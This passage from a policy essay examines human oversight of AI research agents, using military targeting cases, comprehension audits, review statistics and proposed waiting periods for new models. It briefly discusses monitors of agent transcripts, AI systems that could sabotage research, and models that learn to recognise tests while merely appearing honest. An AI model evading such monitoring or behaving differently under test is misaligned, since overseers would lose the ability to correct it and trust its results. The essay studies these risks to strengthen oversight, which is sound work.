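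The weapons conditions then apply almost unchanged to the release, but not to each finding behind it. A twenty-minute approval may be enough for a provisional result but inadequate three weeks later, when the release depends on that result. Quéguiner notes that under the law of war, an attacker must update the information if time has passed between the planning and the attack. A company could likewise recheck every result a release depends on just before the release goes ahead.

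It would also need people who are prepared to refuse. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human decision-makers override.

In the military, much of the work that determines who dies is done slowly, at a desk. American doctrine separates deliberate targets, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targets, which turn up during operations. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, imagines an intelligence analyst who has to list ten priority targets and asks an AI platform for help, much as she might ask one for restaurants. DiNapoli points out that such software is not a weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons therefore doesn't cover it, and many such tools fall outside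 formal weapons reviews.

The attack on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 began with a slow error of this sort. The United States had classified the site as a naval facility. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on American media. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

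The strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. Former military leaders cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Military lawyers could examine that list, and human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

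Accounts of what caused the Minab school strike differ. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. The investigators in 凤凰网's account also blame excessive reliance on AI, because some staff expected Palantir's Maven intelligence platform to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relaying CNN, says that officials, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* mentions the fast pace of the operation's first phase. The evidence comes largely from unnamed officials. In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress were still asking for the official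 findings.

The accounts agree that the target information was years out of date. A wrong entry in a target database is much like a false research finding. The people who relied on the entry could not see the error, the correction was in another system, and the harm came only when somebody used the entry. Nearly seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike. That was ample time to deliberate, but it did not help because nobody with authority over the target acted on the note.

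The law at least provided a standard for judging the failure. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which echoes Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Quéguiner thinks its duty to verify targets restates law that already existed.

It is therefore more useful to distinguish stored claims from the acts that rely on them. Both are common in war and in research. Stored claims, such as a target entry or a finding, need a date, regular checks and a way for corrections to reach everyone who uses them. For an act such as a strike or a release, there needs to be a person who knows enough, has had time to think and can still refuse.

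### Dignity without a victim

One argument for human control of weapons applies even if the machines make no mistakes. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, objects to machines choosing human targets even if they can do it lawfully. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews forms of the argument. Some writers focus on the person targeted, who becomes an object to destroy and has no chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity. Others focus on the decision, and hold that ending a life requires considered human judgement. Heyns adds that the people in whose name the machine kills lose an opportunity to act as moral persons. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019) recommends that campaigners put dignity, rather than the risk to civilians, at the core of their message.

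The dignity argument is contested even for weapons. Sharkey reports that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but denies that using them is demeaning in itself. Sharkey points out that drones and remote-controlled missiles can cause the same dread, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes that using a machine shows basic respect if the machine acts as a responsible combatant would, which is a test a machine might pass.

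The argument mostly fails for research. It depends on a target who can complain, and a false result about a training method isn't about anyone. If a badly tested model later harms somebody, that person can complain of carelessness, but the complaint would be the same if a human had run the test. The demand for considered judgement is about killing. Nobody thinks, for example, that using a program to check the Navier–Stokes proof is an affront to anyone.

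Some findings about people are exceptions. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* warns that systems which generate targets may treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". The same worry would apply to research that sorts identifiable people into threats and non-threats for an army or a police force. Heyns's point about acting as moral persons also applies, though weakly, to decisions about which AI systems to build and what values to give them. There are good reasons to keep those decisions with people, but they have more to do with self-government than with dignity, a word Birnbacher complains that writers already inflate.

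For most research, human deliberation is justified to the extent that it catches errors and prevents bad uses. Heyns would reject an autonomous weapon on grounds of dignity even if it obeyed the law better than any soldier. But if an AI checker caught more false findings than a human overseer, and people could verify this without relying on the checker's own reports, they would have no dignity-based reason to insist on the human.

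## What an overseer must know

Under the weapons criteria, a commander must know what a weapon will do in the setting where it will strike, but need not know how its guidance system is engineered. By the same standard, an overseer of research agents must understand the agent, the particular piece of work, and the consequences if the organisation accepts that work.

### The agent, the work and the consequences

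Armies learn how a weapon behaves by testing it, and a company can learn how an agent behaves in the same way. OpenAI's agents do far better at watching training runs than at writing the code that serves models, so an overseer who knew only their average success rate would trust them too much with the serving code. But testing reveals less about an agent than about a missile, which does roughly the same thing each time, because the agent chooses its own steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures beforehand, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. At best, the overseer knows how often an agent fails at a given kind of task. They can know that about one in five monitoring jobs goes wrong without knowing whether today's did.

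Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, avoid trusting the system out of habit, interpret its output and override it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the article does not specify well how much understanding is enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically do all this at each decision. A company's in-house research agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act.

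An overseer can be better informed about the work being judged than a commander is about a strike. The commander has to judge before the strike, whereas the overseer usually judges an experiment that has already run and left a record of its code, data and results. Finding the part of the record that matters is difficult. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between having the right information, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. In the leaked evaluation, the summary left out where the training data came from, so the overseer could not notice or interpret that information.

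A longer explanation from the agent might not have helped. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system produces its outputs, and says that whether either is adequate depends on who needs it and for what. An overseer deciding whether to change a training recipe needs to know why the evidence supports the new method, which a step-by-step account of what the agent did may not explain.

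Consequences are the hardest thing for an overseer to know. A commander can study a map of the target area, but nobody can know which projects will use a finding next month. The overseer can still restrict how the finding is used, much as a crew that cannot name its target can restrict where the weapon goes. Someone who approves a finding for only one training run knows far more about its effects than someone who approves it for any use.

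An overseer can therefore meet the commander's standard fairly well for the piece of work. For the agent, the overseer can know only a set of success rates, and can meet the standard for the consequences only where the approval sets limits.

### Knowledge held by a team

One person rarely knows all of this, even without AI. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of how developers work with AI coding assistants, treats software architecture and quality assurance as ways to divide up systems too large for one person to understand. In its survey, developers who understood AI-written code tended to have helped write it or to be on a team with shared conventions. Seniority did not predict understanding, so a senior person's approval is poor evidence that anyone understood the work.

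A team can provide oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for several people overseeing a system together, and for overseers who have learned to spot AI failures without being experts in the task. Military staffs already share judgement among analysts, lawyers and a commander.

But a team can have knowledge it cannot use. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* treats a repository that contains the answer as a resource that becomes collective understanding only when people have a usable connection to it. The analyst's note about the Minab site was a resource that lacked this connection.

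Some errors also span two people's areas. If one researcher knows everything about the training data and another knows everything about the test, both could still miss that the two overlap. A project with ten components has 45 pairs of components, so somebody has to decide which pairs to check and who will check them.

### Evidence that people understand less

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers who use AI still learn what they are working with. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. According to Anthropic's account, the engineers had a ten-minute warm-up, then 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone knew a quiz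 would follow and took it without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.01). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. This is worrying for oversight because an overseer's job is similar.

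How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and the four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect who they were. The participants were also learning something new and took the quiz minutes later. An experienced researcher may have more knowledge to lose, or may retain it better.

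Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand their own project, which is closer to oversight. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code (*d* > 0.80), even though the agent showed them its edits for approval and summarised what it had done. With the agent, novices produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less well, so a manager who looked only at the finished games could not have told the two groups apart.

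In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people directly oversaw an agent while doing programming tasks with it. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it.

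Developers' own impressions are mixed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and they reported that AI helped them understand unfamiliar code and languages faster. This may well be true, and it fits the good scores of the people who questioned the assistant about Trio. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) also surveyed developers, who reported that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design, though they found and fixed bugs about as often as before. The experiment with silent defects makes it hard to give much weight to anyone's feeling of having understood.

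Mitchell and colleagues connect such results with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over when something goes wrong. Agents also ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop, since developers train models on human feedback, and feedback from worn-out overseers may reinforce the problem. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation, so its argument applies to AI research partly by analogy.

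Some researchers at AI companies describe the same thing happening to them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who has days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, says that staff now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Three accounts are too few to show how common this is, but they come from people who work where the automation has gone furthest.

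Bodkin and colleagues collected data on 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and counted the comments that human reviewers left on changes that the projects adopted. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.44 on changes with it.

The study's totals imply that longer changes account for roughly two-thirds of that fall in comments per line. By those totals, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody reads closely, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies at the frontier.

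Reviewers are handling far more code and making slightly fewer comments on each change. Over the same period, the share of changes without detected AI use that received any human review stayed near 80%, so anyone who counted only reviews would have missed both trends.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight requires a minimum understanding of the task, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. To meet it, a person must be able to test an output beyond asking whether it looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. The person need not be able to do the whole job by hand. For example, a developer may forget a language's syntax but must still be able to reason about how the program could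 fail.

Lin and colleagues think that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold instead of declining gradually. While everything goes well, the AI makes up for whatever its user does not understand. When something unusual happens, nobody can work out which assumption failed. This account is plausible, but they do not measure a threshold, and none of the experiments on programmers shows one. A gradual loss of understanding would also look sudden if the occasions that reveal it are rare.

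Their practical advice applies either way. An organisation should write down what each overseer has to understand and regularly test that understanding without AI, for instance by planting a bug and asking the overseer to diagnose it. If overseers fall short, the organisation should redesign the work, change the human role or move the oversight to someone who can do it.

### Comprehension audits

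In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to enforce such a minimum at AI companies. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't explain it, the company has to stop relying on the work. The auditors would ideally come from outside the company. They need expert technical knowledge of the field and enough time inside the company to learn its methods and read its code.

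Each audit examines one contribution, a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment with its conclusions or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

The auditors can do only a fixed number of audits. They pick some contributions because they are important or new, some because of warning signs such as a drop in review comments, and some at random, so that the results also show how the company is doing overall. They prepare in secret and tell the team only when they schedule the meeting, which leaves too little time to cram. If the team does not turn up within the allotted period, the contribution goes on hold.

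The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to compose answers. They have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The auditors follow up on weak answers instead of keeping to a script. Different people may answer different questions, as long as each important aspect has at least one person who can answer for it. Some aspects require deeper answers than others.

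| Tier | Aspects of the contribution | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, including datasets; how the software behaves; the research process | Thorough knowledge, including how the thing can fail |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| Limited | Model internals; root causes of model behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

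The audit has three grades. A pass may come with optional recommendations. A conditional pass covers gaps in a less critical part, or gaps that a departing colleague left behind, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap causes a failure. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have verified the fix. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the company must roll back the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. A failure must not affect anyone's performance review, which keeps the audit separate from the question of who is responsible for an error.

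Two invented cases in the proposal illustrate the grading. In one, a team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The lead explains the design well but, when asked about runs that stop early, wrongly answers that the software excludes them. It actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could select a model from an aborted run. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change and all its other process metrics looked healthy.

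In the other case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, reruns the benchmark with a different random seed on another machine, gets normal numbers and reports those. The engineer cannot justify discarding the first run. The team still passes because the engineer knows what happened and what remains unexplained, and the auditors only give advice about the bad decision. This is a sensible standard for a test of understanding, but it means a team can pass with a wrong finding.

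### How many audits are enough

The size of the budget follows from a short calculation. Let *f* be the share of contributions whose teams would fail, and suppose the auditors choose contributions at random. Each audit then ends without a failure with probability 1 − *f*. If the outcomes are independent, all *n* audits do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the probability *d* of finding at least one failure is

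*d* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Rearranging gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *d*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*).

For a failure rate of 25% and a detection probability of 99%, *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = −4.605 / −0.2877 ≈ 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so the company needs 17. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a modest number of audits for one quarter. If only 5% of teams would fail, the same detection probability requires 90 audits.

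The formula assumes that the auditors never miss a real failure. If they miss half of them, the effective rate drops from 25% to 12.5%, and the company needs 35 audits instead of 17. The audits also reveal less about the company than the 99% suggests. Even if only 5% of teams would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time, so finding one doesn't show whether failures are widespread or limited to a few teams. And 17 passes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 16%.

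Nobody has tried any of this at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one team in ten would fail. They estimate the pilot would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company 150, excluding the work of setting up access.

### Models that nobody understands

The lowest tier is meant to answer the objection that nobody can fully explain why a trained model behaves as it does, so an honest test of understanding would fail everyone. The answer is fair because a team can know which data a model trained on and what a test measured without knowing what happens inside the model. It also matches the commander's standard, which requires knowing what the weapon will do but not the physics behind it.

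The exemption for root causes is awkward for alignment research, though. If a model answers honestly in every test, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. The team does not have to know which, because that is a question about the root cause of the model's behaviour. It should at least know that it cannot tell the two apart from its results, and a strict auditor could count knowing this as part of being familiar with the results.

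Clymer and colleagues want developers to fully understand the experiments that evaluate risk, not just be familiar with them, and they would not let AI assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. For an audit of a safety finding, it could be reasonable to move the analysis of results to the deepest tier.

### More work than people can understand

The harder objection is that understanding does not scale. Sampling reduces the work of auditing, but somebody still has to understand every contribution, since any of them might be audited. A company with 30,000 agents would soon be limited by how much its people can take in. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit because they intend the audits to slow the research.

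AI companies are moving toward directing their agents less closely. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a coming stage in which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Some contributions may then have no human who directed them closely enough to be worth examining.

Lin and colleagues argue that better AI will not make human understanding unnecessary. Better systems fail less often, so people get less practice at handling failures and do worse when a serious one comes. This shows that the skill will decay, but not that people will always be the best safeguard against rare failures, since AI checkers might become better at those too. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that AI review is adequate without human understanding. The burden of proof seems to fall on those who want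 to do without human understanding.

The load also depends on what overseers need to understand. To check a machine-checked proof, an overseer needs to understand little beyond the statement it proves. For other work, Lin and colleagues suggest specifying the minimal invariants, the conditions that must hold whatever the details. In an evaluation, one invariant is that the model has not trained on the test questions. A list of such conditions probably grows much more slowly than the volume of code, and an overseer can require evidence for each without reading everything the agents wrote. This approach works for known kinds of error but is little use against new ones, which require the deeper understanding that is hard for overseers to maintain.

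The leaked evaluation is of the familiar kind. Its overseer would have failed a comprehension audit at the first question about the training data, because datasets are in the deepest tier. But if the company produced 500 contributions a quarter and audited 17 at random, the chance of picking this one would be 3.4%, and by the time of the audit other agents would long since have built on it. Before approving the result, the overseer needed to know that the agents took training examples from a shared store and that such stores can contain test questions. If the overseer also knew that other teams' agents would adopt the result by morning, that would have been a good reason to ask whether this store contained any.

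## Time to deliberate when nothing forces haste

An overseer may know what to ask about a result and still have to decide before anyone can answer. A standard example in the weapons debate is the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet. About ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

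The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained mainly to recognise threats, not false alarms, and had no working link to their headquarters, where staff had a wider view of the airspace. In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board added that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. In one minute, a crew could do little more than compare the system's classification with other readings from the same system. People with no other source of information will usually accept a machine's answer, even if they are free to overrule it. Some of the weapons criteria therefore require that operators have time as well as authority.

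But the crew could not take ten minutes to think, because they might have been killed if the Tornado really had been a missile. Most of the deliberation behind a one-minute decision has to happen earlier, when people write the rules for classifying targets and train the crews.

Research rarely forces overseers to decide quickly, except in emergencies such as an agent doing damage while it runs. They can usually choose to wait, and how much is lost by waiting depends largely on what the company and its rivals are doing.

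### Where the hurry comes from

Mathematicians had been trying to settle the Navier–Stokes problem for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its own attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its agents had a solution by 5 September, and OpenAI published it on the 8th. Nothing about the problem itself required an answer that week. Despite the race, OpenAI took 17 hours to have the proof checked by machine.

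Competition over products may create stronger pressure. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company forecast that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anyone who believes this will think losing a week now is worse than losing one later. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

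Idle compute also creates pressure to decide quickly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes solution cost "millions of dollars". If the figure was $3 million, the 88 hours of work cost about $34,000 an hour, and few managers would want to pay that while someone spends an afternoon reading. But the compute doesn't have to sit idle during a review. OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes once it looked the most promising, and a company can also move agents off a project that is waiting for approval. During the wait, the company then loses only the difference in value between that project and the next best one.

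Companies set most of their deadlines themselves. In late November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off training a model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The head of a company can therefore move a deadline even when doing so is very expensive. An overseer three levels down usually can't, and may experience the deadline as an emergency imposed from outside.

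### More output than reading time

One person would need thousands of years to read the 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes solution. To keep up with the agents during their 88 hours of work, OpenAI would have needed about 77,000 people reading day and night at about 240 words a minute. Even a year's delay would not have helped much, because OpenAI would still have needed 3,800 full-time readers.

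People read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's safety monitors flag each week. Reading them all would take 42 full-time reviewers at one minute per transcript, or 417 at ten minutes. A large AI company could hire that many people, so the shortage of readers is a staffing decision. Whether the company should hire them depends on how many of the flags are false alarms.

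Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before people choose which ones to read. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising or the human review, so it is hard to know what gets lost. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them, although reviewers could presumably speed up in an emergency. Anthropic says its reviews almost always take place within a week of the activity. A week is plenty of time to think about one transcript, but this only helps with the transcripts that people open.

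The same shortage affects ordinary code review. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would now need a full working day to give each line the same attention. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which is useful, but the company estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

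### How a fixed human step caps the speed-up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. His argument also applies to a research project in which agents get faster and people don't. Let *h* be the share of the project's original duration that the overseer spends deliberating, and let the agents do everything else *k* times as fast. The project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of its original time, so the speed-up is

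*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/*h*. For example, a project might originally last 100 hours, ten of which the overseer spends thinking.

| Speed of the agents' part | Total time | Speed-up | Share of time spent deliberating | Speed-up if the overseer takes only 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 hours | 1 | 10% | 1.05 |
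| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 | 53% | 7.1 |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 | 92% | 17 |
| Unlimited | 10 hours | 10 | 100% | 20 |

In the first four columns, the overseer thinks for ten hours in every row. Cutting this to five hours barely shortens the project at the agents' original speed, but it makes the project nearly twice as fast once the agents are 100 times as fast. The pressure to deliberate less therefore grows as agents get faster, even if the reasons for deliberating are as good as before.

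The formula overstates the slowdown in one respect, because it assumes that all work stops while the overseer thinks. Agents can work on something else in the meantime, so a finding that waits two days delays only the work that depends on it. The overseers' attention is a firmer limit. If an overseer can think carefully for 20 hours a week and each finding takes two hours, the overseer can review ten findings a week, however long each one waits.

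Human thought isn't the only slow step either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that if researchers did their own work about five times as fast, overall AI progress would only be twice as fast. Putting *S* = 2 and *k* = 5 into Amdahl's formula gives *h* = 0.375, as if more than a third of the process were steps that faster work can't shorten, such as experiments waiting for compute. This use of the formula is loose, but it suggests that an overseer could do a fair amount of thinking while the company waits for something else.

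*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites preliminary evidence that AI systems building better AI systems could overcome the slowdown from tasks that are hard to automate. If so, bottlenecks from technical difficulty may not last. A human step that a company deliberately keeps would still limit the speed of research, but only until the company decides to remove it.

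### Waiting periods for new models

Current proposals for imposed delay mostly concern new models rather than individual findings. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes barring a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after it files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, since some problems of more capable models take longer to show up. The auditor could release a model early to deal with a specific emergency.

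An overseer who wants more time usually has to justify it to impatient colleagues. Setting a fixed number of days avoids that, but it gives a harmless model and a dangerous one the same amount of time unless someone adjusts it.

A rule that delays a model's release can leave the company free to use the model for research throughout the wait. In one order, the American government asks developers for access to certain models up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI*. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement.

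In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose letting companies use a model for AI research and development only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. Companies could still train newer models. The lag would stretch out the period of rapid progress and delay the point when AI systems can sabotage research or align their successors to themselves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses such a rule mathematically by replacing *φ*(*F*(*t*)), the current model's contribution to research, with *φ*(*F*(*t* − *ℓ*)), the contribution of the model from *ℓ* months before.

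Amodei has since proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

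The faster models improve, the more these lags would hold back the agents. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, a model *ℓ* months behind the newest can reliably complete tasks 2^(−*ℓ*/4) times as long as the newest can. That is 92% as long for a 14-day lag, 71% for 60 days and 21% for nine months. Only the nine-month lag would greatly reduce how much agents could do without supervision.

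Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the shorter waits in a forecasting model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the nine-month proposal. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures are as uncertain as the forecast, but the mechanism is plausible.

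A nine-month lag would give overseers time to learn how often a model fails at each kind of task, and by then outside users would have found many of its faults. Such forecasts don't include this benefit. But a lag does not give anyone longer to judge a particular finding. An agent running on a nine-month-old model could still produce the leaked evaluation, and other agents could still adopt it by the next morning.

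### Delays for individual findings

A company could instead make the delay depend on what is at stake. Suppose a finding is wrong with probability *p*, and relying on it if it is wrong would cost *L*. Each hour of checking costs *c*. If there is an error, *t* hours of checking expose it with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*), where a larger *τ* means that errors are harder to find. Another hour is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs, so checking should stop when

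(*pL*/*τ*) e^(−*t*/*τ*) = *c*, which gives *t* = *τ* ln(*pL* / (*cτ*)).

With invented values of *p* = 10%, *c* = $1,000 and *τ* = 4 hours, a possible loss of $50,000 justifies about an hour of checking, $1 million justifies 13 hours, and $100 million justifies 31. If the possible loss is under $40,000, the overseer should approve the finding at once. Checking time grows much more slowly than the stakes because the checker finds most problems early. A company could therefore allow plenty of time for its few most important findings if it approved the trivial ones without checking.

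*L* is the weak point, because the people who estimate it will often want the result, and a finding's stakes can change when somebody puts it to a new use. It is safer to set a delay for each use of a finding. In the leaked evaluation, the overseer could have let other agents experiment with the new method at once, delayed the change to the standard recipe for a few days, and delayed the removal of the old honesty check for longer.

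Another option is batch review, in which agents' findings accumulate during the week and a group of people judges them together on Friday. If findings arrive evenly, each waits three and a half days on average. Reviewers can also compare findings, and might notice that five separate results all depend on one shared store of training data. The danger is that the group rushes to clear the batch. Forty findings in a four-hour meeting get six minutes each, much less than the twenty that the leaked evaluation received, and the last few will probably get even less. Batches need a size limit, with any remaining findings left for the following week.

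All of these methods delay the results of research, but a company can also reduce the compute that goes into it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on the compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. Running fewer experiments would also leave the same overseers with fewer results to judge, though the proposal isn't about deliberation. A waiting period doesn't reduce the number of results. If 500 findings a quarter enter a two-week wait, overseers still receive 500 a quarter once the first two weeks have passed.

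### Delay without attention

The most damaging objection to waiting periods is that they achieve nothing if nobody uses the time. The outdated target entry for the school in Minab had gone uncorrected for almost seven years. A company could hold every finding for a week without anyone looking at it, and still truthfully report that all its approvals followed a deliberation period.

The obvious remedy is to tie the delay to some work. Annawang mentions that a wait could end when a condition is met instead of on a date. For a finding, the condition might be that a named person has read the evidence and a second team has repeated the test on new questions. But people in a hurry can meet a condition carelessly on the first afternoon. A minimum number of days combined with required work would be harder to rush than either one alone.

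Sometimes waiting helps even when no one is examining the result, because a slow experiment finishes or another team reports a bug in a shared tool. But people find many errors only when they use a result, and a strict quarantine would prevent that use. It seems better to allow limited use during the wait, in experiments that nothing else relies on.

### Rivals that will not wait

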